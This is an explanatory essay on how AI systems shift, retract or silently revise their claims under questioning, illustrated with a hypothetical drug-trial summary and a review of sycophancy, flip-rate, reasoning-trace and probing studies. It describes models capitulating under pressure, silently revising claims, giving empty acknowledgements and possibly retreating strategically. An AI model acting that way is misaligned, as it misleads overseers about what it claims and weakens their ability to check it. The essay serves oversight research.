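# Detecting when an AI system shifts its claims under questioning

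## What it means for a system to shift its claim

An AI system shifts its claim when it stops defending the claim it first made in a conversation and starts defending a different one. Some shifts are honest corrections, but others leave the questioner believing that the original answer survived an objection when the system had dropped it. The difference matters because questioning is one of the main ways people check AI systems, and an objection tests an answer only if the system doesn't swap that answer for another.

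Suppose an analyst at a hospital asks a language model to summarise a trial in which 800 patients took either a new blood-pressure drug or a placebo for a year. The model writes, "The trial shows that the drug prevents heart attacks." The analyst objects that nine patients on the drug had heart attacks, compared with ten on the placebo, a difference that chance easily explains. The model answers, "The trial shows a clear fall in blood pressure, which is a major risk factor for heart attacks, so the result is well supported." The fall in blood pressure is real, but it is a different result from the one the analyst questioned, which was the drug's effect on heart attacks.

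The model's opening sentence is a claim, which is a statement that a system puts forward as true and that someone else can check or dispute. Making the claim creates a commitment, which means the model is answerable for the claim during the dialogue, whether or not it believes it. In formal dialogue games such as the one in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), claiming or conceding something adds it to the speaker's commitment store, a public record of current commitments, and retracting it removes it. The analyst here is the overseer, meaning the person, organisation or trusted program responsible for checking the system. The analyst is also the judge, who reads the exchange and decides which claim to accept, though an overseer could give the judging to someone else or to a second model.

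### Five ways to shift

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, which a ditch protects only against light attack. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when raiders press hard, and return when the raiders leave. In argument, the bailey is the exciting claim and the motte is the dull one that nobody can refute. The model makes a motte-and-bailey retreat if it tells the analyst that it only ever meant that the drug lowers blood pressure, then writes in the recommendation two pages later that the hospital should buy the drug "because it prevents heart attacks". The return is a large part of the diagnosis, because Shackel's complaint was about people who go back and forth, and an overseer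 who stops reading once the model has backed down will miss it.

Many people call the motte and bailey a fallacy. In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel objected that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a motte and bailey is a doctrine, a body of propositions that people can exploit in many bad arguments. If the fault lay in a single argument, nobody could accuse a group in which some members assert the bailey and others defend the motte, but Shackel thinks the accusation is fair when they all declare allegiance to the same doctrine. An AI system that runs as several copies could split the roles in the same way, with one copy writing the report and another answering questions about it.

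Shackel also denied that the retreat is usually equivocation, which means using one expression in two senses so that an argument seems to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life, and happiness is also the end of life (in the sense of its purpose), so death must be happiness. The drug-trial model equivocates if it writes that the trial proved the drug effective, that patients at risk of a heart attack need an effective drug, and that they therefore need this one. "Effective" means lowering blood pressure in the first claim and preventing heart attacks in the second. The retreat and equivocation do overlap in what Shackel calls Troll's Truisms, ambiguous sentences with one trivial reading and one exciting one. His example is "Morality is socially constructed," which sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains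 that "morality" meant people's beliefs about right and wrong.

In goalpost-moving, the standard of evidence changes, while the wording of the claim can stay the same. Suppose a model agrees, before anyone looks at the results, that equal numbers of heart attacks in the two groups after one year would count against its claim. The numbers come out nearly equal, and the model then writes that only a five-year trial could test the claim. Asking for a longer trial may be medically sound, but the model changed the standard after failing it and did not concede the failure. A model can do the same with other people's evidence, by asking for a second trial and, after getting it, asking for a third. Comparing early and late versions of the claim will not reveal these changes, so someone has to write the standard down in advance.

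A speaker can also redefine a word to exclude a counterexample. Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads that Mr Angus MacSporran of Aberdeen has done worse, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. In the drug-trial version, the model claims that the drug protects everyone who takes it as prescribed. The analyst finds a patient who took every dose and still had a heart attack, and the model replies that she cannot have been a true responder. Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* explains that "all swans are white" is false but informative, while "all true swans are white" means only "all white swans are white". Words like "true", "real" and "genuine" are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove that the speaker has committed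 a fallacy. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues that the move can be legitimate in some contexts, such as dialogues about how to classify or define something. If the trial's protocol had defined a responder in advance by the fall in blood pressure after four weeks, the model's reply would be a claim that the patient's records could refute.

In silent revision, the plainest of the five, the system replaces an earlier claim with a different one without mentioning the change. For example, the analyst asks for a clean copy of the summary, and the sentence about preventing heart attacks now reads "improves markers of cardiovascular risk", under a note describing the text as lightly edited. The "Hedging" entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a speaker who does this repeatedly. She calls David totally selfish, then totally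 selfish about money, then totally selfish about money except at the charity auction, as if her claim had stayed the same. A motte-and-bailey retreat includes a statement about the past ("I only meant...") that the overseer can check against the record, but silent revision includes no such statement.

A system can also keep qualifying a claim until nothing remains of it. In Flew's *Theology & Falsification*, first published in 1950, a believer insists that a gardener tends a clearing in the jungle. When no gardener appears, the believer says he is invisible, then intangible, then undetectable by any means, until a sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew's remedy was to ask what would count against the claim. An overseer can ask a model this before raising any objection, then hold the model to its answer.

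### When a change is legitimate

Faced with MacSporran, Flew wrote, the chauvinist ought to withdraw, perhaps to a weaker claim about most Scots or some. So the weakening itself is not what is wrong with any of these moves. Often it is exactly what the evidence calls for. A change is legitimate when it meets three conditions:

- The system has met new evidence or a new argument that bears on the claim.
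- It states openly that the claim has changed. Where it gives the old claim up, this statement is a retraction.
- It withdraws whatever rested on the old claim.

In a reply that passes, the system would tell the analyst something like, "The heart-attack counts do not support what I wrote, so I withdraw it. The trial shows only a fall in blood pressure. I also withdraw my estimate of savings on cardiac care, because it assumed fewer heart attacks."

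The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to the first two conditions. On its account, speakers are not guilty of hedging if they accept the counterevidence, admit that the original claim was wrong and then revise it. The third condition is easy to forget but may matter most in practice. A hospital acts on the recommendation, so correcting the claim on page one does little good if the purchase order on page nine is still based on the old one.

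"New" should be read broadly. The heart-attack counts were in the trial report from the start, and the analyst connected them to the claim. A model that rereads the report unprompted and finds its own mistake has also found a reason. The question "Are you sure?" doesn't give the model a reason, although it may prompt the model to look for one.

Never retracting a claim is also a fault. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe for the view that dialogue becomes pointless with a partner who always hedges or one who never retracts. Henselmans and colleagues had nine models defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas against critical questions. They scored how stable each model's commitments were, but kept that score out of their measures of quality and failure, because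 a model that changes its stance under questioning may be responding properly to a new consideration. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (the excessive accommodation of a user's views), criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting every changed answer as sycophantic.

Whether a weaker claim is warranted often depends on material outside the conversation. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They tracked whether each of the authors' claims came out kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9 per cent of the claims, and no other model retracted more than 1 per cent. That looks like timidity. Yet when two PhD students checked its rewrites against the full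 papers, most of the retractions turned out to correct overstated claims or explanations, while most of the extra qualifications they checked told a careful reader nothing useful. One model was making good and empty retreats side by side, and the paragraphs alone were not enough to sort them. (These were the authors' claims and not the model's own, which makes the study a near relative of the drug-trial case.)

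### Clarification and retreat

In a clarification, unlike a correction or a retreat, the original statement was open to several readings and the speaker picks one. If the model had written only that "the drug worked", it could fairly explain that it meant the effect on blood pressure. "The drug prevents heart attacks" can't be read that way. The reply, "I meant that it lowers blood pressure", is the same in both cases, so an overseer can tell them apart only by looking at the first statement and how the speaker used it.

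Shackel's treatment of Michel Foucault suggests a test. Foucault made striking statements about truth and power, but also wrote that by "truth" he meant a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with that definition throughout the passage, and the result was mundane. If a model reports that something "prevents heart attacks" and explains under questioning that it meant "lowers blood pressure", an overseer can substitute the second phrase throughout the report and check whether the conclusions still follow. A prediction of fewer cardiac admissions, for example, would need the stronger claim, so the explanation would be a retreat. If all the conclusions still follow, the model was probably just being unclear.

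The test gives no result when no conclusion in the report depends on the disputed phrase. Some statements are also so vague that the speaker had no particular meaning in mind. This vagueness has been a problem in experiments on AI debate too.

### Three causes behind one transcript

How language models produce text is relevant to why they shift their claims. A model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the earlier conversation. In an ordinary chat, it keeps no separate record of its claims, so an earlier claim can affect a later reply only as part of that text, which also contains the user's objections. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer.

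Models typically cannot see their earlier reasoning traces, so Henselmans and colleagues had to paste each model's reasoning back into the conversation before asking about it. One provider returned the reasoning only in encrypted form, and two others supplied summaries. A model that writes "I only meant blood pressure" may therefore be interpreting its old sentence from the outside, much as the analyst does.

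In a variant of the example, the analyst offers no figures and writes only, "That seems far too strong," and the model gives the same answer about blood pressure. At least three causes could produce this transcript.

**Capitulation** means that a model gives up its answer under pressure, without new evidence or argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that under sustained challenge every model tested eventually conceded claims it had firmly defended, or at best suspended judgment. The models first conceded abstract points, such as whether their confidence meant anything, and the concessions then spread to factual claims. *SPINE* (2026), which has a second model challenge the first for up to 25 turns, found that models often concede while the correct position remains in their reasoning traces. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) calls this "unfaithful capitulation", as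 opposed to "faithful collapse", where the reasoning and the answer both become wrong.

Some of the evidence suggests that models capitulate because of how they respond to any new text in their input, rather than from a wish to please the user. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's disagreement from the answer the user proposed, and found that for short factual questions the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the shift. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also move towards a claim that the prompt attributes to someone other than the user, and that when an apparently reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. On this view, a model that gives way takes too little account of whether the new text is a reason to change its claim.

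The model may **lose track** of what still applies in the conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested this with users' requirements. Compared with a plain multi-turn version of the same tasks, models scored about 8 points lower in dialogues that ended with the original requirements still standing, and 5.6 points lower in dialogues that ended with revised ones. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related fault, in which an old interpretation keeps distorting replies after the user has clarified. Losing track could look much like Shackel's pattern, because the strong claim about heart attacks remains in the conversation after the model has backed away from it, and the model may return to it without planning to.

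**Strategic retreat.** The system moves to the weaker claim because it is easier to defend, while the stronger one still influences the judge. Human debaters arguing for false answers have behaved this way, avoiding the weak parts of their case. The evidence for models is less direct. Liao and colleagues found that models softened 3 to 11 per cent of the claims in a text when asked only to polish it, and 14 to 33 per cent when asked to make it withstand review, answer a reviewer's likely concerns or face harsh reviewers. The prospect of criticism therefore affects how much a model claims. But GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy and didn't mention reviewers, which fits checking claims for accuracy at least as well as it fits avoiding criticism.

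So detecting a shift does not establish intent, whether in a person or an AI system. Flew thought that a speaker could qualify an assertion until nothing was left of it without noticing, and most researchers on fallacies accept that people commit them unintentionally. If a model's reasoning trace contained a plan to retreat from a claim and return to it later, that would be strong evidence that the shift was strategic. The absence of such a plan is weak evidence that it was not, because models can rationalise a bias in their reasoning without mentioning it, as Henselmans and colleagues point out.

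The overseer can still act on the shift without knowing its cause. The analyst can hold the model to its original claim, ask for a retraction and strike out the savings estimate. The cause matters more to someone repairing the system, who can investigate it by rerunning the conversation with one thing changed. If the claim weakens just as much after a neutral remark as after an objection, pressure is probably not the explanation. If the claim holds in a short conversation but weakens in a long one, it is more likely that the model lost track of what it had said. Strategic retreat is harder to isolate, because a model rewarded in training for surviving objections could learn to shift its claims in the same way without forming any plan that a trace would reveal.

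## How often models change their answers when challenged

Researchers usually study shifting claims by asking a model a question whose answer they know, objecting to its reply without giving evidence, and recording what it answers next. The number of objections ranges from one to eight or more.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) turned challenging a model's answers into a standard procedure, the FlipFlop experiment. They ran 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks, using five objections such as "Are you sure?" and "I don't think so, are you sure?" Their flip rate counts every change of answer, including corrections. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4, the most accurate of the ten, changed 13 per cent.

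All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4's score still fell, because it had few wrong answers to change. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 88 right, then abandoned 10 per cent of those answers, or about nine. It changed 30 per cent of its 12 wrong answers, or three to four. Its score would have fallen even if each of those three or four changes had produced the right answer.

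A model that changes a wrong answer may pick another wrong one, so *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses two narrower measures. Its flip rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong, and its recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that become correct. A small Qwen model and a small Llama model had flip rates of about 42 and 43 per cent. Their recovery rates under the same objections were only 12.5 and 14 per cent.

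A third measure, the time to first flip, is the round in which a model first changes its answer. It distinguishes a model that changes its answer at the first objection from one that keeps its answer through seven objections, even if both end up wrong.

### Eight objections in a row

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models that work out their answers in a reasoning trace, using 700 four-option questions from 39 subjects. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they raised eight objections in random order. In these, the user expressed doubt (in two ways), suggested a wrong option (in two ways), claimed expertise, cited majority opinion, complained of feeling misled, or called the response stupid.

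Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, the older baseline model, but the nine differed greatly from one another. The published counts imply that GPT-OSS-120B changed 30 of its 621 correct first answers (5 per cent) to wrong ones in at least one later round. The equivalent figures were 103 of 640 (16 per cent) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 260 of 643 (40 per cent) for DeepSeek-R1 and 347 of 664 (52 per cent) for Claude 4.5. Claude 4.5 also had the most correct first answers, so a model with high initial accuracy can still abandon many of its correct answers when challenged.

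Many of these flips were temporary. Claude 4.5 recovered the right answer in 175 of its 347 cases, and in another 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times. A check that compared only the first answer with the last would miss at least half of Claude 4.5's flips. Li and colleagues also point out that several models scored higher in the later rounds than on their first answers. Those rounds followed only correct first answers, so the higher scores are not evidence for the paper's suggestion that the models were recovering from errors.

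Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection for every model, while claiming expertise was the least effective overall. Claiming expertise may not have helped in the 2023 results either, although the flip rate was higher when a user claimed a PhD in linguistics (47 per cent) than when a user asked "Are you sure?" (27 per cent). The PhD message also included the words "I don't think so", and the flip rate was 57 per cent when a user wrote those words without mentioning a degree.

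Li and colleagues attribute half of all failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but they assigned these labels largely according to which objection came before the model changed its answer, so the labels are weak evidence of the cause. The models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the words in the answer, was also a poor predictor of whether a correct answer would change. Models changed 9.3 per cent of the correct answers in the least confident third and 6.2 per cent of those in the most confident third.

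The same team had earlier studied when models give way. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here a conversation "survives" until the model's first wrong answer. The hazard, h, is the chance of failing in a given round after surviving all the earlier ones, and the chance of surviving t rounds is

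S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

A model with a constant hazard of 5 per cent, meaning a 5 per cent chance of giving up a correct answer at each objection, would keep about 66 per cent of its correct answers through eight objections. Statisticians call a conversation censored if it reaches round eight without a wrong answer, because they know only that any failure would have come later.

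The data covered 36,951 turns from nine models on the same 700 questions. A sharp change in meaning from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher risk that the model would change its answer, while a larger total change over the conversation seemed to lower that risk. The second result may be partly an artefact, because the total can only grow, so longer conversations tend to have higher totals. The user's messages also came from fixed templates, so a "sharp change" is mostly a switch from one kind of objection to another.

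The team's warning system may be more useful to an overseer. It estimates the risk of failure in the next two turns from the course of the conversation, the subject, the difficulty and which model is answering, without checking whether any answer is right. In 140 conversations held out for testing, it gave a warning before 76 per cent of the failures, typically two turns ahead. It also gave a warning in 19 per cent of the conversations that stayed correct. The researchers ran it only on finished conversations, so nobody knows yet whether a warning would help prevent a failure.

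### Right reasoning, wrong answer

A flip rate is based only on final answers, but *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, by the same three researchers, also examines the reasoning trace. In each conversation, the researchers asked a question and then objected eight times, repeating the question after each objection, for a total of nine rounds. They used three sets of 700 questions: the four-option set from their earlier work (MT-Consistency), a harder set with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro), and school mathematics problems with numerical answers (GSM8K).

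In every round, a language model read the reasoning trace without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which answer the trace reached. The trace and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. A right trace with a wrong final answer counts as unfaithful capitulation. In one example, the model being tested was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the options again in its trace and settled on C, the correct option, but then answered D.

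The main tests used Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The flip rate below counts questions that the model answered correctly at first and wrongly in at least one later round.

| Questions | Reasoning | Flip rate | First flips counted | Trace still right at first flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% |
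| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 25 | 32.0% |

Reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's flip rate by more than half. On MT-Consistency with reasoning off, the trace was no longer clearly right at about 156 of the 179 first flips. With reasoning on, that number fell to about 33, while the number of flips with a right trace rose from about 23 to 34. These counts suggest that reasoning helped the model keep reaching the right conclusion but did not help it report that conclusion.

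The mathematics problems are consistent with this, because the answer to a calculation is also its last step, which leaves less room for the reasoning and the answer to differ. The share of right traces was 55 per cent when the researchers removed the options from MT-Consistency and asked for short written answers, so the result was not limited to multiple choice. Part of the contrast between the two modes is built in, though, because a model that writes no separate trace has less opportunity to contradict one. There is little evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B had a right trace at 53 per cent of its first flips on MMLU-Pro, but there were only 17 such flips.

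To check the labels, GPT-4o reread 100 of the traces behind unfaithful capitulations. It found the same answer in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different answer in one. The researchers also measured which option Qwen3-32B would choose if it had to answer immediately after its trace. It favoured the correct option in 84 per cent of the unfaithful cases, so the error arose between the end of the trace and the answer in the full reply. These errors were most common in rounds where the user had proposed a wrong option.

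One way to repair replies in which the trace and the answer disagree is to have the model rewrite the answer to match the trace. The researchers tried this on two benchmarks, and accuracy fell on both. On MT-Consistency, 13 per cent of the rewrites corrected an error and 56 per cent introduced one. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19 and 35 per cent. They think the model may pick up the user's wrong option when it rewrites the answer, because a trace written under pressure also discusses that option. A disagreement between trace and answer is therefore a reason to investigate, but an overseer can't assume that the trace is correct.

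### The same model under a different objection

Most of these experiments lack a control. A model may give a different answer when asked twice, even without an objection, because its output is partly random. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed every conversation with only the user's objection removed. They then subtracted the share of answers that changed in this control from the share that changed after the objection. On longer arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 reversed up to 26 per cent of its answers in the control. In an ordinary flip rate, those changes would have looked like effects of pressure.

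Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays with eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing users who state the opposite opinion with users who merely dispute the answer. On 240 short moral stories, how far a model moved under one kind of objection barely predicted how far it moved under the other. A fairly confident opposing opinion increased GPT-5-mini's changes by 38 points, while a mild dispute increased them by 5. For Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points, respectively. A ranking of models by flip rate therefore depends on the kind of objection, which helps explain why published rankings disagree.

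How much a model shifts also depends on the questions. Huang and Zhang asked each question 21 times to find the ones on which a model's own answers were divided. Objections had effects nearly 40 points larger on those questions than on ones where all 21 answers agreed. Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on ten divided questions, 17.5 points on questions where its answers had been unanimous, and 25.5 points across the whole set. Opus 5 did not move on either the divided or the unanimous questions.

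The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so the researchers also used arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection. Its share of replies with visible working rose from 15 per cent in the control to between 70 and 91 per cent under four of the six civil objections, and most of those replies ended on the correct answer. It gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when faced with an opposing opinion. When it showed no working, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time. In one reply it said it was recalculating, showed no working, and asserted the opposite answer with a new wrong number.

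Showing working can also make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 some earlier answers with a full derivation that contained one false step. When the answers were merely disputed, the model kept these far more often than wrong answers that only stated a value. It still corrected the false derivations in 57 and 38 per cent of replies under two kinds of dispute, while it abandoned true ones in only 6 and 4 per cent. A model that keeps its answer and shows its working may therefore still be wrong, so the overseer has to check the working.

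### Too much movement and too little

Whether a model changes its mind too easily depends on how much the objection should count. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's view than that view's value as evidence justifies. Ideally, researchers would compare the model's shift with the one given by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Nobody knows the numbers the formula requires in ordinary conversation, so researchers have to build situations where they are known.

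Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Then they told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, had picked the same option or the opposite one, or they concealed the choice. (The adviser did not exist.)

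Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees. Bayes' rule sets the new confidence at

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If p is 0.8 and a is 0.7, the result is about 0.63, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. It should switch only if a is greater than p, meaning the adviser is more reliable than the model's own first judgement.

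Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, departed from Bayes' rule in two ways. First, it changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when it could not see its earlier answer, but in only 13.1 per cent when it could, although seeing that answer gave it no new evidence. Second, it gave opposing advice more weight than the rule allows, and much more than it gave to agreeing advice.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used a simpler standard that needs no probabilities. When a model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note with supporting evidence. In a variant, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. These are the averages over four sets of questions:

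| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a note | Corrected by the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

An ideal model would have a low number in the first column and high numbers in the other two. Qwen3 8B lost the fewest right answers, but it also corrected the fewest wrong ones. A note helped all four models less when the user presented it as an opinion, which doesn't fit the idea that they simply defer to users. These models are small, and larger ones may be better at telling pressure from evidence. But when Ma and colleagues trained the models to resist pressure, the models often became worse at accepting evidence, which is a problem for any attempt to train systems to stand by their claims.

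Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probabilities with those given by Bayesian updating, with and without social pressure. Pressure to agree with a claim increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards it, and usually reduced the error when the model had moved too little. That reduction was accidental, but a test that scored only the final probability would count it as better reasoning.

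### Long conversations

Models can also change position when nobody is objecting to a particular answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them another task, and then asked the same questions again. In one version, the task was a ten-round debate between two models about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent. When the other model used a specific persuasive technique, GPT-5's figure rose as high as 72.7 per cent.

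In another version, the models read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures and then answered survey questions about politics. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. Changes were smaller when the models did their own web research, probably because they kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

Many of these questions have no known answer, and a debate contains arguments, so some of the changes may have been reasonable. That is less likely for the changes after reading. When Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each survey question in a few of the texts, they found no consistent reduction in the shift. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its positions after reading the full text and between 83 and 90 per cent after reading the masked versions. It seems to have responded more to the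 general slant of the text than to specific evidence. The researchers also had the models choose between tools that implied different positions. These actions changed too, but not always by the same amount as the models' statements. GPT-5 changed 40.6 per cent of its actions after a debate.

An overseer might hope to avoid these problems by looking inside the model. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that separates true answers from false ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in Gemma 3 27B using basic yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious, or describes the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

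The separation between true and false answers largely held for general science questions. It reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, so false answers looked true by the original measure. The model's replies followed the same pattern. After the chakras conversation, it still got 95 per cent of general factual questions right, but its score on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero. When Gemma read an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the measure swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is adopting a role suggested by the conversation, rather than that its underlying knowledge has changed.

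The researchers tested only a few conversations, some of them deliberately strange, and they measured the model's internal state after supplying an answer, so they can't say whether that state causes the model's replies. Still, the result suggests that a lie detector that reads a model's internal state and was calibrated on short exchanges could miss a false claim late in a long one, when an overseer may need it most.

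### What a changed option leaves out

Most of these experiments record which of a few options a model chose. The model in the drug-trial example answered freely, and its claim changed from "prevents heart attacks" to "shows a clear fall in blood pressure". A yes-or-no question about whether the drug worked would miss this change, because the answer would be "yes" both times.

The usual procedure removes the replies in which a model is most likely to back away from its answer. Laban and colleagues could extract a definite answer from over 95 per cent of first replies but only 82 per cent of replies to an objection, mostly because the model rambled without confirming or changing its answer. They then asked, "What is your final answer to the initial question?" and recorded the response. Huang and Zhang had the user end each objection by asking for a verdict in a fixed form. This makes the results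 easy to count, but a model that hedges for a paragraph and then repeats its original answer is counted as holding firm, and a changed answer is counted the same way whether or not the model admits the change.

Open-ended debates have a similar problem. In SYCON Bench, a user objects for five rounds, and a second model labels each reply as for, against or neutral towards the original position. *FIGS* points out that one label per reply misses cases where the model gradually accommodates the user without changing sides. It adds that the user never offers a valid reason to change, so a model that would ignore even good arguments gets the same score as one that resists only empty pressure.

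A rating from 0 to 100 can show a weakening in a model's position that a yes-or-no answer hides. Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement with a statement on this scale, and after a debate GPT-5's ratings had moved an average of 29 points away from its first position. But the researchers wrote the statement and kept it fixed, so a rating can miss a change in how the model interprets it. For example, a model might keep agreeing that "the drug is effective" while changing what it means by "effective", and its rating might stay the same.

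## Whether models admit that they have changed position

A flip rate measures how often a model changes its answers, but not whether it acknowledges the changes. A model can change an answer without saying so, or announce a change it hasn't made. Changing and acknowledging can therefore combine in four ways. The examples below continue the drug trial, after the analyst has pointed out that heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

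| | The model says its claim has changed | The model doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim changes** | Open correction: "I withdraw the claim about heart attacks. The trial shows only a fall in blood pressure." | Silent revision: the next draft reads "improves markers of cardiovascular risk", under a note about light edits. |
| **The claim stays** | Empty acknowledgement: "You're right, I've fixed that," but the report still recommends the drug "because it prevents heart attacks". | Claim maintained: "I still think the trial shows that the drug prevents heart attacks." |

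A model that openly maintains its claim may be wrong, but the analyst still knows what it claims. Changing the claim without saying so, or saying it has changed when it hasn't, does more damage because it misleads the analyst about what the report now claims.

### Retracting an answer the model knows is wrong

It is fair to fault a model for not retracting a claim only if it could have recognised the mistake. Yang and Jia (2025) designed a test around this condition in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using questions that models often get wrong. Some asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others named a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for the child, which is harder for models than naming the parent when given the celebrity.

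When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers asked it about that answer in a separate conversation. For example, if it had named Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician from New York, they asked where she was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it. Then they put the answer back at the start of the model's response to the original question and let the model continue writing, without objecting or asking it to check. If the model then said that the answer didn't fit the question, they counted this as a retraction, whether or not it found a better answer.

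Recall is the share of a model's wrong answers that it retracted. Precision is the share of its retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Recall, birthplace questions | Precision | Recall, celebrity questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

When the small models retracted an answer, they were usually right to do so, but they failed to retract at least 74 per cent of their recognisable errors. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53 per cent of its recognisable errors on the birthplace questions.

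Yang and Jia considered whether a model treats its wrong answer as true while writing it, or registers the error and doesn't mention it. To distinguish these explanations, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on right and wrong answers from unrelated quizzes. They then applied it just after each model had answered. The probe was poor at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. A model can apparently have learned that Clinton was born in Chicago and still treat her name as a correct answer just after writing it. Yang and Jia call this momentary assessment the model's belief.

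They then changed the belief directly. For each layer of the model, they took the average internal state after right quiz answers and subtracted the average after wrong ones, which gave a direction v. At the last piece of text in a new answer, they shifted the internal state h to

h′ = h ± αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all their answers, and pushing towards "right" brought retractions close to zero. This is good evidence that belief influences retraction. It doesn't make a model more discerning, though, because the push towards "wrong" affects right answers too. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 97 per cent of its wrong answers, but half of its retractions were of right ones.

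Part of the effect depends on whether the model keeps writing. In 74 per cent of the birthplace cases, Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after its answer, before it could mention a conflicting fact. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, recall rose from 26 to 57 per cent, but it didn't rise on the celebrity questions. Asking a model to say more about its answer may therefore be an easy but unreliable way to draw out some retractions.

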